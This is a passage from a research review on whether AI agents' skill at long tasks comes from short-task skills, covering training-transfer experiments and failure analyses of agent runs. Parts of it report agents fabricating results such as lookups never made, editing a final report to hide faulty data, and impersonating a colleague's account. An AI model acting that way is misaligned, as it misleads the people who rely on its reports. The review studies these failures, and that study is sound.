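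The definition of a short task then becomes important. A competition problem might take a good student ten minutes, but a model may write thousands of words about it, make a mistake, notice it and start again. Reinforcement learning strengthens the behavior in successful attempts, including those where the model recovered from a mistake. So a problem that is short in human time can give the model practice at something like a long run. Since time horizons are measured in human time, a recovery skill learned this way still counts as short-to-long transfer and so supports emergent competence. This doesn't mean that every long-task skill can be learned from short problems. The models in *R-HORIZON* also had reasoning training, and they still divided their effort badly.

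### What a supplied plan hides

Each turn of the running-total task has one right answer, and the model never has to decide what to do. Failure therefore indicates a problem with execution, but a model that passes might still be very bad at choosing what to do. For this reason, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* treats success on its task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

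*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests some of what is missing by asking models about forks, which are points in a long task where the better choice depends on what happens later. On average, models did worse at forks with a longer time horizon. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest made little difference, changing accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned longest about the forks they most often got wrong, so they may have recognised which ones were hard.

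But each fork is a single question, so these failures show a low p on one kind of step, not a σ_j below 1. A defender of emergent competence can expect better models to answer such questions better, just as they do other hard questions, while a defender of separate skills can argue that a model has to see how many projects turn out before it can tell which early choices cause trouble. Tasks like the running total can't settle this at any length, because they contain no forks.

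## Experiments on whether short-task training transfers to long tasks

Testing a finished model can reveal a gap between its performance on short and long tasks. To learn whether more practice on short tasks would close that gap, researchers have to train copies of one model on tasks of different lengths and then test all the copies on long tasks. The published experiments of this kind use small models and appear to contradict each other.

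### Training on single problems and on chains

Motwani and colleagues made long tasks by chaining problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, so that each problem uses the previous answer. In one chain, a babysitter works for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. In the next problem, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and the problem is to find how much more money the buyer needs, which is $5. In the last, that 5 is the number of pages in each letter someone writes to two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages the person writes in a year. The model receives the whole chain at once and has to give the final number.

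Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved 82.8% of the problems when given them one at a time. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two problems, but it solved 35.1%. The ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate, σ_2, is about 0.51. So after solving the first problem, the model was only about half as likely to solve the second as it would have been if given the second alone.

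The researchers then trained copies of this model by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer. Some copies were trained on single problems. Others followed a curriculum that moved from easy tasks to harder ones, with 200 training steps on single problems, 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The values of σ_j in the table are calculated from Motwani and colleagues' published accuracies.

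| Training | Single problems (p) | Chains of two | σ_2 | σ_3 | σ_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Single problems, 200 steps | 83.2% | 39.4% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Single problems, long run | 86.8% | 37.1% | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Chains of up to two | 85.9% | 56.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Chains of up to three | 84.9% | 56.2% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
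| Chains of up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The long run on single problems used as much computing power as the whole curriculum. It raised p by four points and left σ_2 at about 0.5, while the curriculum raised σ_2 to 0.79. The two copies ended up almost equally good at single problems. A hidden difference in p cannot explain the gap in σ_2, because at 86% accuracy a difference large enough to matter would be easy to see. The curriculum copy's p was 0.8 points lower, which is well within chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. A real difference in that direction would mean that each copy was better on one measure, which a single underlying ability cannot produce.

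The result also counts against a simple form of the flexible emergent view, in which both kinds of error shrink together. The long training run on single problems removed nearly a quarter of the errors on single problems. If it had also brought σ_2 closer to 1 by the same proportion, the model would have solved 47% of chains of two. It actually solved 37.1%, close to the 38.5% expected if σ_2 had not changed. A defender of emergent competence can reply that training a small model on school problems makes it better at them without making it more capable in general, and the experiment can't rule that out.

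The evidence is less clear on whether each length needs its own practice. Training on chains of two hardly changed σ_3, which rose only when the model practised on chains of three. But σ_4 does not follow this pattern, though its estimates are rough because so few long chains succeed. Practice did help at lengths just beyond those in training. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.2% after training on chains of up to four, and training on chains of five added only another 0.6 points.

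Reinforcement learning might only make a model more likely to produce correct answers that it could already produce occasionally. To test this, Motwani and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts at chains of six, seven and eight problems, all longer than any in training, and counted a chain as solved if any attempt was right (a measure called pass@128). The copy trained on single problems did about as well as the original model, while the curriculum copies did much better. They conclude that the curriculum taught new abilities. This is suggestive, but 128 attempts can miss rare successes. Without adding a new ability, training could raise a model's success rate on a chain from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 100, which would raise its chance of solving the chain within 128 attempts from 12% to 72%.

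Training on chains also improved results on some tasks that look nothing like the chains. Accuracy on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. The average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half of the 30 problems to about three, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Scores on two tests of long texts rose by about three points each, and scores on geometry and a simulation game fell by about one. None of these tests measures the steps separately, so the gains could come from a higher σ_j or from greater accuracy at hard steps.

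### Whether chaining makes the second problem harder

σ_2 would also fall below 1 if the second problem were harder in the chain than in its original form. Chaining replaces an ordinary number with one that depends on an earlier answer, and the result may be odd, such as a letter of 37.5 pages. Motwani and colleagues filtered out chains with mismatched types or units, but a problem can pass those checks and still look strange. The model also has to understand that a label such as "Answer #1" stands for a number it must work out first.

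To explain the whole shortfall, this would have to cut the model's accuracy on the second problem from 83% to 42%. Results on GSM-Symbolic suggest a smaller drop. This benchmark rewrites GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and its harder versions add one or two conditions to each problem. The same model solved 67% of the problems with one added condition and 43% of those with two. An unusual number probably adds less difficulty than an extra condition, so 67% is a fairly pessimistic guess for the second problem in a chain. At that accuracy, the model should have solved 56% of chains of two, but it solved only 35%. Harder problems could therefore account for more than a third of the shortfall, but probably not for all of it. A direct test would pose each second problem alone with the new number already filled in.

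The unfamiliar format is harder to rule out. Most of the rise in σ_2 came in the first 200 steps of practice on chains, and a model that only had to learn the notation might well improve that quickly. But learning the notation would not explain why the model then got twice as many logic puzzles right. Stronger models also lose less in chains of this kind. In *R-HORIZON*, which joins much harder problems in a similar way, the average σ_j ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, so a value of 0.51 may be typical only of small models without reasoning training.

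### Longer puzzles with the same rules

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, found that training on shorter tasks can carry over to longer ones. They varied the number of moves a task required while keeping the rules for choosing a move the same. The tasks were Sudoku, in which more empty cells make a longer puzzle; Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle; and web navigation. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short summary of the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, with a check on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the web task was WebShop, a simulated online shop.

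Training directly on the longer versions was unstable, and performance could collapse. Kim and colleagues made it stable by reducing the number of separate decisions, either by letting the model make several moves in one turn or by dividing the goal into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 box of the Sudoku grid. Models trained this way then solved longer tasks than they had practised on. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), another summary, reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45, and attributes this to greater accuracy at each step.

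The emergent-competence hypothesis predicts this result, but Sudoku is an easy case for it. The board shows every earlier move, so the model has nothing to remember. Once the model has correctly filled 15 of 45 empty cells, it faces a puzzle with 30 empty cells, a length it has practised. The increase from 30 to 45 is also small. If σ_j is 1, a model that solves 80% of puzzles with 30 empty cells should solve 72% of those with 45. WisPaper gives no success rate at 45 to compare with this prediction.

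In these experiments, the model could handle more steps of a familiar kind, but practice helped much less on puzzles that required a solving technique absent from training. If long projects contain kinds of steps that never occur in short ones, such as choosing a design that will be easy to change later, success at long Sudoku puzzles is little evidence of how well a model would handle those projects.

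Research on reinforcement learning outside language models gives reasons to expect either result. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent can learn from nearby goals and then reach distant ones, roughly because the best move towards a distant goal is also the best move towards a point on the way there. But the agent has to know which points lie on the way. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) points out that the best move towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole environment, so it becomes harder to learn as goals get further away, even with perfect estimates of how good each move is. One remedy is to train one part of the agent to choose nearby subgoals and another to reach them. Choosing subgoals may be a skill that short tasks do not teach. Sudoku hardly tests this skill, since any correctly filled cell brings the puzzle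 closer to completion.

### Why long tasks are hard to train on

Kim and colleagues found that long tasks were hard to train on even when the rules for each move did not change. This difficulty can arise even if σ_j is 1, so it is not evidence that long tasks need different skills. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 20-step task in about 1% of attempts, and it learns little from the failures. Training also penalizes every action in a failed run, including the correct ones. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* identifies these two problems as the root causes of the difficulty and addresses them by giving credit for milestones along the way.

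Motwani and colleagues measured the low σ_2 in the chains of school problems before they trained anything, so it is a different kind of evidence. Their results also illustrate the training problem. A copy of the model trained only on chains of five solved 1.5% of them, down from 3.6% before training, although it improved at chains of two. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with length if training starts on full-length chains, but only in proportion to length with a curriculum. Short chains are therefore useful for training under either hypothesis.

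How much harder training becomes as tasks get longer depends on the task. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that no universal formula relates task length to noise in the training signal. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that web agents trained with a limit of 20 interactions learned slowly at first. They later did better than agents with tighter limits on a complex site that required exploration, but hardly differed from them on a simple forum. *LexiHorizon* (2026) reports that agents that search for information may fill their context before they give an answer, so training gets no feedback on the run.

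In *KLong* (2026), one complete task could take more than 12 hours, which made ordinary reinforcement learning on whole tasks infeasible. The developers first trained the model to imitate overlapping pieces of thousands of long runs, which came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, according to the abstract. They then used reinforcement learning with a time limit that rose in stages. This method may well produce a better agent, but it combines long examples, a curriculum and additional training. To attribute the improvement to skills that only long tasks teach, researchers would need to compare the agent with a copy that received the same amount of training on short tasks.

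### How training cost grows with depth

The horizon length hypothesis, an old idea in AI forecasting, holds that the computing power needed for training grows with the length of the task. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that curricula and transfer from other tasks reduce the computing power needed so much that the hypothesis gives poor estimates.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured the cost directly with ScaleLogic, a program that generates logic problems. Each problem contains facts, rules such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and usually four possible conclusions, of which exactly one follows. The depth D is the number of levels of inference between the given facts and the conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning and recorded how many training steps, T, it needed to answer 90%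 of new problems correctly. The results fitted a power law closely:

T ∝ D^γ

With if-then rules alone, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed. When the problems also used "and", "not", "or" and rules about everyone, γ rose to 2.60, and doubling the depth required about six times as much training. γ also depended on which depths the model trained on and in what order. In a logic with if-then rules and "and", it was 1.33 when the depth increased gradually, 1.70 with a random mix of depths and 2.36 when the model trained only at the greatest depth. At those rates, making proofs four times as deep would require about 6, 11 and 26 times as much training.

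The random mix worked reasonably well here, which casts doubt on one comparison in the study of school problems. In that study, a copy of the model trained on a random mix of chain lengths fell from 35% to 13% on chains of two. Something about that training run probably caused the drop, since mixing lengths does not generally prevent a model from learning.

The smooth rise in required training is mild evidence against the idea that models suddenly need a new skill at some depth. Wang and colleagues separately tested whether training at one depth prepares a model for another, using the richest logic. Models trained on deeper proofs could solve deeper problems than they had seen, but even those trained to depths of 12 and 14 fell to the level of guessing at about three times their training depth. If a model got 80% right at its training depth, and the number of steps grew in proportion to depth,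 independent errors would still leave it with 51% at three times the depth, compared with 25% for guessing. The larger drop looks like a falling σ_j, but the number of steps may grow faster than the depth, because one conclusion may need several premises, each with its own proof.

Practice on deep proofs did not always help much with other work, either. If-then problems up to depth 16 raised the average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning tests by 0.5 points, while problems in the richest logic, up to depth 12, raised it by 8.1. If length alone taught a general habit of keeping track, the if-then problems should have taught it too. But each if-then rule depends on only one fact, so those problems may have given the model little to keep track of.

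### What the model sees in longer workflows

The most severe failure of transfer is in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, where models learned by imitating correct examples. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that had mastered four-step workflows completed few with eight steps and none with sixteen.

The workflows consist of simple operations on tables, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. Software does the calculations. At each step, the model sees every table produced so far and chooses between two suggested operations. To keep earlier mistakes from affecting later steps, the researchers restored the correct state before each step and then asked the model to choose. After step four of the sixteen-step workflows, it was right only 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. It had handled the same kinds of operation almost perfectly in short workflows,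 so σ_j was about 0.5 even without earlier errors.

The researchers then hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next step. Without any further training, the same model chose correctly 98.3% of the time after step four and completed 18 out of 20 sixteen-step workflows. Evidently, it could carry out sixteen steps in a row, and the full display had caused its failures. The reduced display also shows the model which tables are relevant. When the researchers named the relevant tables but left everything visible, the model completed 7 out of 20 workflows. With both the names and the reduced display, it completed 19.

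Adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step workflows made the text more than four times as long but reduced completions only from 8 out of 20 to 7, so a longer display was not enough to cause the failure either. The model may have learned to choose partly by how the display looked in short workflows, and later steps looked different. Models trained on sixteen-step workflows were similarly brittle. In three training runs, copies trained with the reduced display completed all 50 test workflows with that display and none of the 50 with the full one. The number of steps had not changed, so the original failure on long workflows may have come more from narrow imitation than from a missing long-task skill.

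Greater general ability could also make up for a lack of practice. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger and newer model with no training on these workflows, completed 19 of 20 eight-step workflows and 16 of 20 sixteen-step workflows using the full display. It made at least one invalid call in every sixteen-step run but usually recovered, which was easy because the software rejected such calls and left the tables unchanged. Qwen3-8B, also without training on the workflows, completed one eight-step workflow and no sixteen-step ones. This favours emergent competence, although the two models differ in more than size.

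The 27-billion-parameter model did show a gap in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. After training on short tasks only, it completed 26 out of 30 attempts at short tasks and 5 out of 30 at long ones. The long tasks involved different kinds of experiments, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to length. Training on a mix of short and long tasks raised the agreement between the model's individual choices and the reference solutions from 70% to 82%, but the model completed fewer tasks, 27 out of 90 instead of 46.

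### Learning when to continue

Longer examples can also teach persistence, the tendency to keep working after something goes wrong. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate the same set of about 59,400 completed runs, in which a stronger model worked at a computer's command line. They cut off each run after roughly 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first version, 8,000 for the second, 12,000 for the third and 16,000 for the fourth. Each version attempted every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, eight times. The versions succeeded in 78, 97, 111 and 110 attempts, respectively.

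The 4,000-token version tended to stop too soon. When extracting data from a website, it found a bug and dismissed it as acceptable, or edited the final report without fixing the faulty data behind it. Another task was to modernise an old Fortran program. The build always failed at first, so every success involved a repair. Successes rose from 2 out of 8 with the shortest examples to 7 out of 8 with the longest. On a password-cracking task, the two versions with shorter examples never succeeded, while the others succeeded 4 and 5 times in runs that averaged about 30 turns.

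With the longest examples, this persistence sometimes did harm. The 16,000-token version would write a working script, then break it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw. Compared with the 12,000-token version, it gained 18 successes on some tasks and lost 19 on others. Many of the changes on individual tasks are small enough to be chance, but the average successful run also grew from 10.8 turns to 12.7.

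These results partly support the separate-skills hypothesis, since the later parts of the runs contained repairs that the openings lacked. But the versions with longer examples also trained on more text, for up to 51 hours instead of 10, and may have become better at every kind of step. If the later parts mainly taught recovery, the share of successes that involved a recovery should have risen a lot. It changed little, falling from 78% with the shortest examples to 75% with the longest by an automatic count of error messages, and rising from 39% to 44% in a manual classification of 36 tasks.

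The overshoot also depended on how the model trained. Dang and colleagues took the 8,000-token version and continued its training on the 75% of longer continuations that it found most predictable. The resulting 16,000-token model succeeded in 126 attempts, up from 110 when they trained on all the full examples from the start. It solved more tasks consistently, but not a wider range of tasks. Training on the least predictable continuations had the opposite effect, adding occasional successes on new tasks. With one of those training sets, successes on the Fortran task fell to 1 out of 8, fewer than with the shortest examples, so long examples are useful only if they contain the behaviour that a task requires.

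### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment counts as short.

| Study | Model and method | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | Single problems | Chains of two | Almost no transfer |
| Motwani and colleagues | Same | Chains of up to four | Chains of five | 9.2% solved, up from 3.6% |
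| Kim and colleagues | 1.7 and 4 billion, reinforcement learning | 20 to 30 empty cells | 45 empty cells | Still solves puzzles |
| Wang and colleagues (ScaleLogic) | 4 billion, reinforcement learning | Depths up to 14 | Three times as deep | No better than guessing |
| *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* | 1.7 billion, imitation | Four steps | Eight and sixteen steps | 5 out of 20, then none |

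A single school problem gives no practice in using one problem's answer in the next. A Sudoku puzzle with 20 empty cells already contains 20 dependent moves, so it is short only compared with one that has 45. When short tasks included linked steps, reinforcement learning produced at least some transfer to longer ones. This fits a version of the separate-skills hypothesis in which models can learn a long-task skill from tasks of modest length. It also fits a flexible version of emergent competence that counts linking steps as part of general ability, though σ_2 hardly changed when the model practised on single problems alone.

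The workflows are an exception, because training on four linked steps did not prepare the model for eight. This may be partly because the model was trained by imitation. A model that learns to copy correct actions can rely on superficial features of its examples, while reinforcement learning rewards any route to the right answer. Wang and colleagues found that imitation on their logic problems did not produce the gains on other tests that reinforcement learning did. But reinforcement learning does not guarantee transfer either, as the copies trained on single problems show.

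Transfer also depends on how a task presents its state. The Sudoku board always shows what the model needs in the same form, and a half-finished long puzzle looks like a short one. In the chains of school problems, the model has to find earlier answers in its own working, and in the workflows it has to find the right table among a growing number. Transfer should be easiest when late steps look much like early ones, which is seldom true of a large software project.

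All the models in the table are far smaller than the leading ones. The success of the untrained 27-billion-parameter model suggests that some of these failures would disappear at a larger scale, but only a transfer test on a frontier model could establish that. None of these experiments shows useful transfer to tasks more than about three times as long as those in training. A model trained on tasks of up to eight hours would have to transfer to tasks about twenty times as long to complete a working month.

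## The errors agents make in long runs

The training experiments used small models on simplified tasks. Records of failed runs show the mistakes that stronger agents make in more realistic work. If agents fail at long tasks for the same reasons they fail at short ones, they should make the same kinds of mistakes at every length, only more of them in longer tasks. If long tasks need separate skills, some kinds of mistakes should be rare in short tasks and common in long ones. The obvious candidates are losing track of the goal, acting on outdated information, persisting with a failed approach and stopping too early.

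Suppose that at every step an agent has a 1% chance of issuing a wrong command and a 0.5% chance of losing the goal, and that either mistake ruins the task. Lost goals will then cause a third of the failures on both 10-step and 100-step tasks. If the agent instead never loses the goal in the first 20 steps but has a 1% chance of losing it at each later step, lost goals will cause no failures on 10-step tasks and about 30% of failures on 40-step tasks.

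Comparing the share of runs that contain each kind of mistake can mislead researchers, because a longer run offers more chances for every kind. If an agent issues a wrong command at 5% of steps and loses the goal at 0.5%, about 40% of 10-step runs will contain a wrong command and 5% a lost goal, a ratio of eight to one. In 100-step runs the figures are 99% and 39%, a ratio of 2.5 to one. Lost goals appear to have become much more important, although neither rate per step has changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing rates per step or by counting only the mistake that first ruined each run.

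### Lengthening the same tasks

HORIZON, a benchmark from April 2026, has the design closest to this test. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could already do and made longer versions of them. Some versions insert steps that the agent can't skip, such as a permission check before a change to a file. Others combine several tasks into one. The researchers define a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it, so buying a pair of headphones online counts as eight actions even if an agent takes more.

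GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both 2025 models, made 3,132 attempts and failed 1,995 of them. Success fell steeply as tasks got longer. In a simulation of two robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate dropped from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% on successively longer ones.

A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven categories. The researchers consider three of these typical of long tasks: forgetting an instruction that is still in the context, losing information that no longer fits in the context, and building on earlier errors. They expect the other four (planning errors, false assumptions, misunderstood instructions and problems with the environment) in tasks of any length. On a sample of 40 failed runs, two experts had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model and one expert had a score of 0.84, which may mean that the model applied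 the categories the way that expert does.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | Planning errors | Other common labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 767 | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, lost context 6.2% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instructions 25.9%, environment 17.3%, lost context 15.1% |
| Database | 84 | 53 | 79.3% | False assumptions 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 78 | 94.9% | |

The paper concludes that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But it breaks down failure types only by domain and by model, not by task length, so the published figures can't confirm this. There may also be few failures on short tasks to compare with those on long ones, because in the web and operating-system domains the researchers chose starting tasks on which GPT-5-mini had succeeded.

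The totals give the conclusion little support. Building on earlier errors accounts for 0.1% of the operating-system failures, or about one run, and for none elsewhere. Lost context accounts for about 11% of all failures, and the shares for each model leave at most 3% for forgotten instructions. The three labels typical of long tasks therefore cover at most 15% of failures, on a benchmark designed to study long tasks. (The figures are not fully consistent. In one place the paper puts lost context, forgetting and false assumptions together at 27.5% of failures, but the shares for each model imply about 15%.)

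About 57% of the failures are planning errors, which the researchers themselves expect on short tasks too. Some of these errors may come from the weak judgment that METR found on tasks of every length. The 95% share of planning errors in the robot simulation is even weaker evidence about length, because the model only wrote out a whole plan at once and software carried it out, so few failures could have had another cause.

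### Where the errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al., November 2026) examines 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents share the work. For each run, Claude read the whole record and looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure.

The fault usually occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the fault was a bad decision the agent made despite having adequate information. In 26% it was a fabrication, such as reporting a lookup that the agent never made, and in 11% it was a misread or overlooked observation. An agent could make any of these mistakes on a short task.

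The agents' response to these errors looks less ordinary. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 of the others, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. Claude also judged that an independent checker reading the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of the faults, and that a fixed statement of the task's requirements could have caught 67%. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs, mainly because the fault usually lay in a plan, task description or stopping rule that the agent would have used again. These are estimates from reading the records, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards.

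The study covers only failed runs, so it can't give error rates, and it does not vary task length. Its closest evidence on the effect of length is a comparison of two systems. Fabrications started 39% of the failures in CaptainAgent, whose runs had a median of 9 steps, and 7% in Magentic-One, whose runs had a median of 33. But the systems also differ in design, so length may have had nothing to do with the difference.

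Single agents also go wrong early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check the labels on 1,184 failed runs of 89 command-line tasks. The mistake that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps. The most common cause was acting on an unverified assumption (31%), followed by missing knowledge (24%) and neglecting a stated requirement (15%).

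If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same at every step and two-thirds of runs failed, as they did here, half of the fatal mistakes would come in the first 37% of the run. Step 7 of 27 is somewhat earlier, at 26%. A lack of skills that matter only late in a task would make the fatal mistakes come later. Defenders of separate skills can answer that an early mistake may still reflect a lack of long-task skill if its effects appear later, as when the decision on Monday to record refunds as negative payments caused damage on Thursday.

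Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, classified 6,967 mistakes in software engineering and general computer use and compared different parts of the same runs. Faulty actions made up 41% of the mistakes in the first third of a run, 48% in the middle and 45% at the end, while the share for reasoning and planning fell from 39% to 34% and then 33%. Memory faults were only 1.2% overall. Setup problems became less common after the start, while stopping wrongly (about 6%) and checking the work badly (about 4%) emerged late.

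An agent can declare a task of any length finished too soon, so these late mistakes can also occur in short runs, although the paper describes them as ones that only a long run produces. The stable mix of errors is equally limited as evidence for emergent competence, because the last third of a long task is not equivalent to a longer task.

The best evidence that the mix of errors changes in long runs comes from data analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on sessions of about 33 related requests each. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a session and the last, and errors in carrying results and definitions forward accounted for 52% to 69% of failures. In one session about Netflix, request 24 was for the current top markets, but with the scores they had before an earlier penalty. Accuracy was much lower on requests like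 this, which short tasks rarely contain, than on requests that started an analysis.

Some of this drop would occur even if every request were equally easy, because late requests build on earlier results, including any errors in them. The benchmark also has no short sessions for comparison. A fairer test would give the model request 24 by itself, along with correct versions of the earlier results it needs.

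### One failed run under each hypothesis

In one run that Zhao and colleagues labelled, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose changes the program git records.

- **Step 2.** The agent searched for the repository and issued a command to move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took this as success, but it was still outside the repository. (A command of this form gives no error when the search finds nothing. It just "moves" the agent to the folder it is already in.)
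- **Step 6.** The agent asked git for the name of the current version of the project and tried to create a new one. Again it saw no output, although git would normally reply with a name, a confirmation or an error. It carried on.
- **Steps 7 to 22.** It wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder, and no error appeared.
- **Step 23.** It told git to include the finished files, and git replied that this was not a repository.

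Someone reading back from step 23 could reasonably call this a planning failure, because the agent built a whole site before checking where it was. On the emergent view, it is a local mistake at step 2, where the agent misread a blank response, which it could have done just as easily on a three-step task. The pages it wrote afterwards made the consequences worse but added no new kind of error.

On the separate-skills view, misreading one blank response was a minor error, and the agent's main failure was never rechecking its assumption. At step 23 the files existed, and moving them into the repository might have been quick. To realize this, the agent had to connect the error message with a command from 21 steps earlier. Zhao and colleagues put the point of no return at step 6, but they define it as the point after which the agent did not recover, so it doesn't show that recovery was impossible.

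HORIZON's labels would not settle the matter, because this run fits the examples given for two of them. One is building on earlier errors, a long-task label, and its operating-system example is a command that fails silently and that the agent treats as successful. The other is an environment problem, which can occur at any length, and its example is a command that fails without the agent noticing.

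Replaying parts of the run would be more informative. If GPT-5 misreads the blank response about as often when given that step alone, the error at step 2 was an ordinary slip. If GPT-5 easily repairs misplaced files as a fresh task but fails at step 23, something about the long run makes the repair harder.

### Why failed runs are hard to compare

Failed runs tend to be longer, so long runs contain more signs of trouble, whatever the cause. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern in all 19 agents it examined. But it also found that when different agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more steps even when the agent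 succeeds. The error-mix test therefore has to use task length, as HORIZON does, rather than run length.

Task difficulty can also mislead, because a pattern that marks failed runs across a whole benchmark may just mark the hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that knows only which task is harder will rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. When comparing runs of the same task, it does no better than chance. Real monitors that watched the early part of a run scored 50% to 55% on these same-task comparisons.

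Differences between runs probably inflate one of Rahman and colleagues' most striking results. In computer use, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. One error could cause the next, through self-conditioning or a damaged file. But mistakes also cluster in particular runs, presumably on harder tasks or with weaker models, where any step is more likely to go wrong. If every run faced a 5.3% risk per step, 74% of runs with 25 steps, a typical length, would contain a mistake, but only 45% of the runs did.

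Automatic labellers are also least reliable on long runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in runs where people had already marked it. The best model found it in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs, and the models' guesses were furthest off in the longest runs. When two models classified the same mistakes, their agreement score was 0.66 for ten broad families but only 0.30 for the specific types the test requires, such as forgetting a sub-goal.

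The record of a run can also mislead people. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the collection that Wang and colleagues used, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labellers had blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25. When an agent doesn't follow an instruction and doesn't comment on it, no labeller can tell whether it overlooked the instruction or chose not to follow it.

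### Patterns that are hard for each side

If an agent ignores evidence in a long run that it would have used in a short task, that counts against the emergent competence hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues found signs of error in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with such signs, agents responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, since error messages in harder tasks are probably harder to act on.

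Long stretches of pointless repetition are even harder to explain as independent errors. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting was reasonable for the first few turns, but not for eighty. If an agent had a 90% chance of waiting at each turn, independent of the other turns, it would wait 81 times in a row in about one of every 5,000 runs. Defenders of emergent competence have to argue either that the growing record of waiting made more waiting likely, or that the model would also answer badly if asked directly what to do after eighty turns without a reply.

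The separate-skills hypothesis doesn't easily explain why most of the mistakes that first send a run wrong are ordinary ones. Unverified assumptions, missing knowledge and fabricated results can also happen in short tasks, and few of the mistakes in these records involve memory. Agents also often recover from errors. Zhao and colleagues found at least one recovery in 71% of successful runs.

Recovery also depends heavily on the kind of work. After a first mistake, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied still solved 72% of software-engineering tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. An agent without any general ability to recover should do badly at both. Failing tests and error messages probably explain the difference, since a software agent can use them to find what is wrong and check that it has fixed it. Within each field, noticing the mistake hardly mattered. Software agents recovered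 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it, and computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time when they had and 16% when they had not.

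## What changes when the scaffold changes

If long tasks need separate skills, a scaffold that keeps notes, stores the plan or checks the work should help far more with long tasks than with short ones. If competence on long tasks instead emerges from the skills used on short ones, such a scaffold should help less as models improve, and retrying or voting on single steps should be enough to make long tasks reliable.

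### How much help each hypothesis expects

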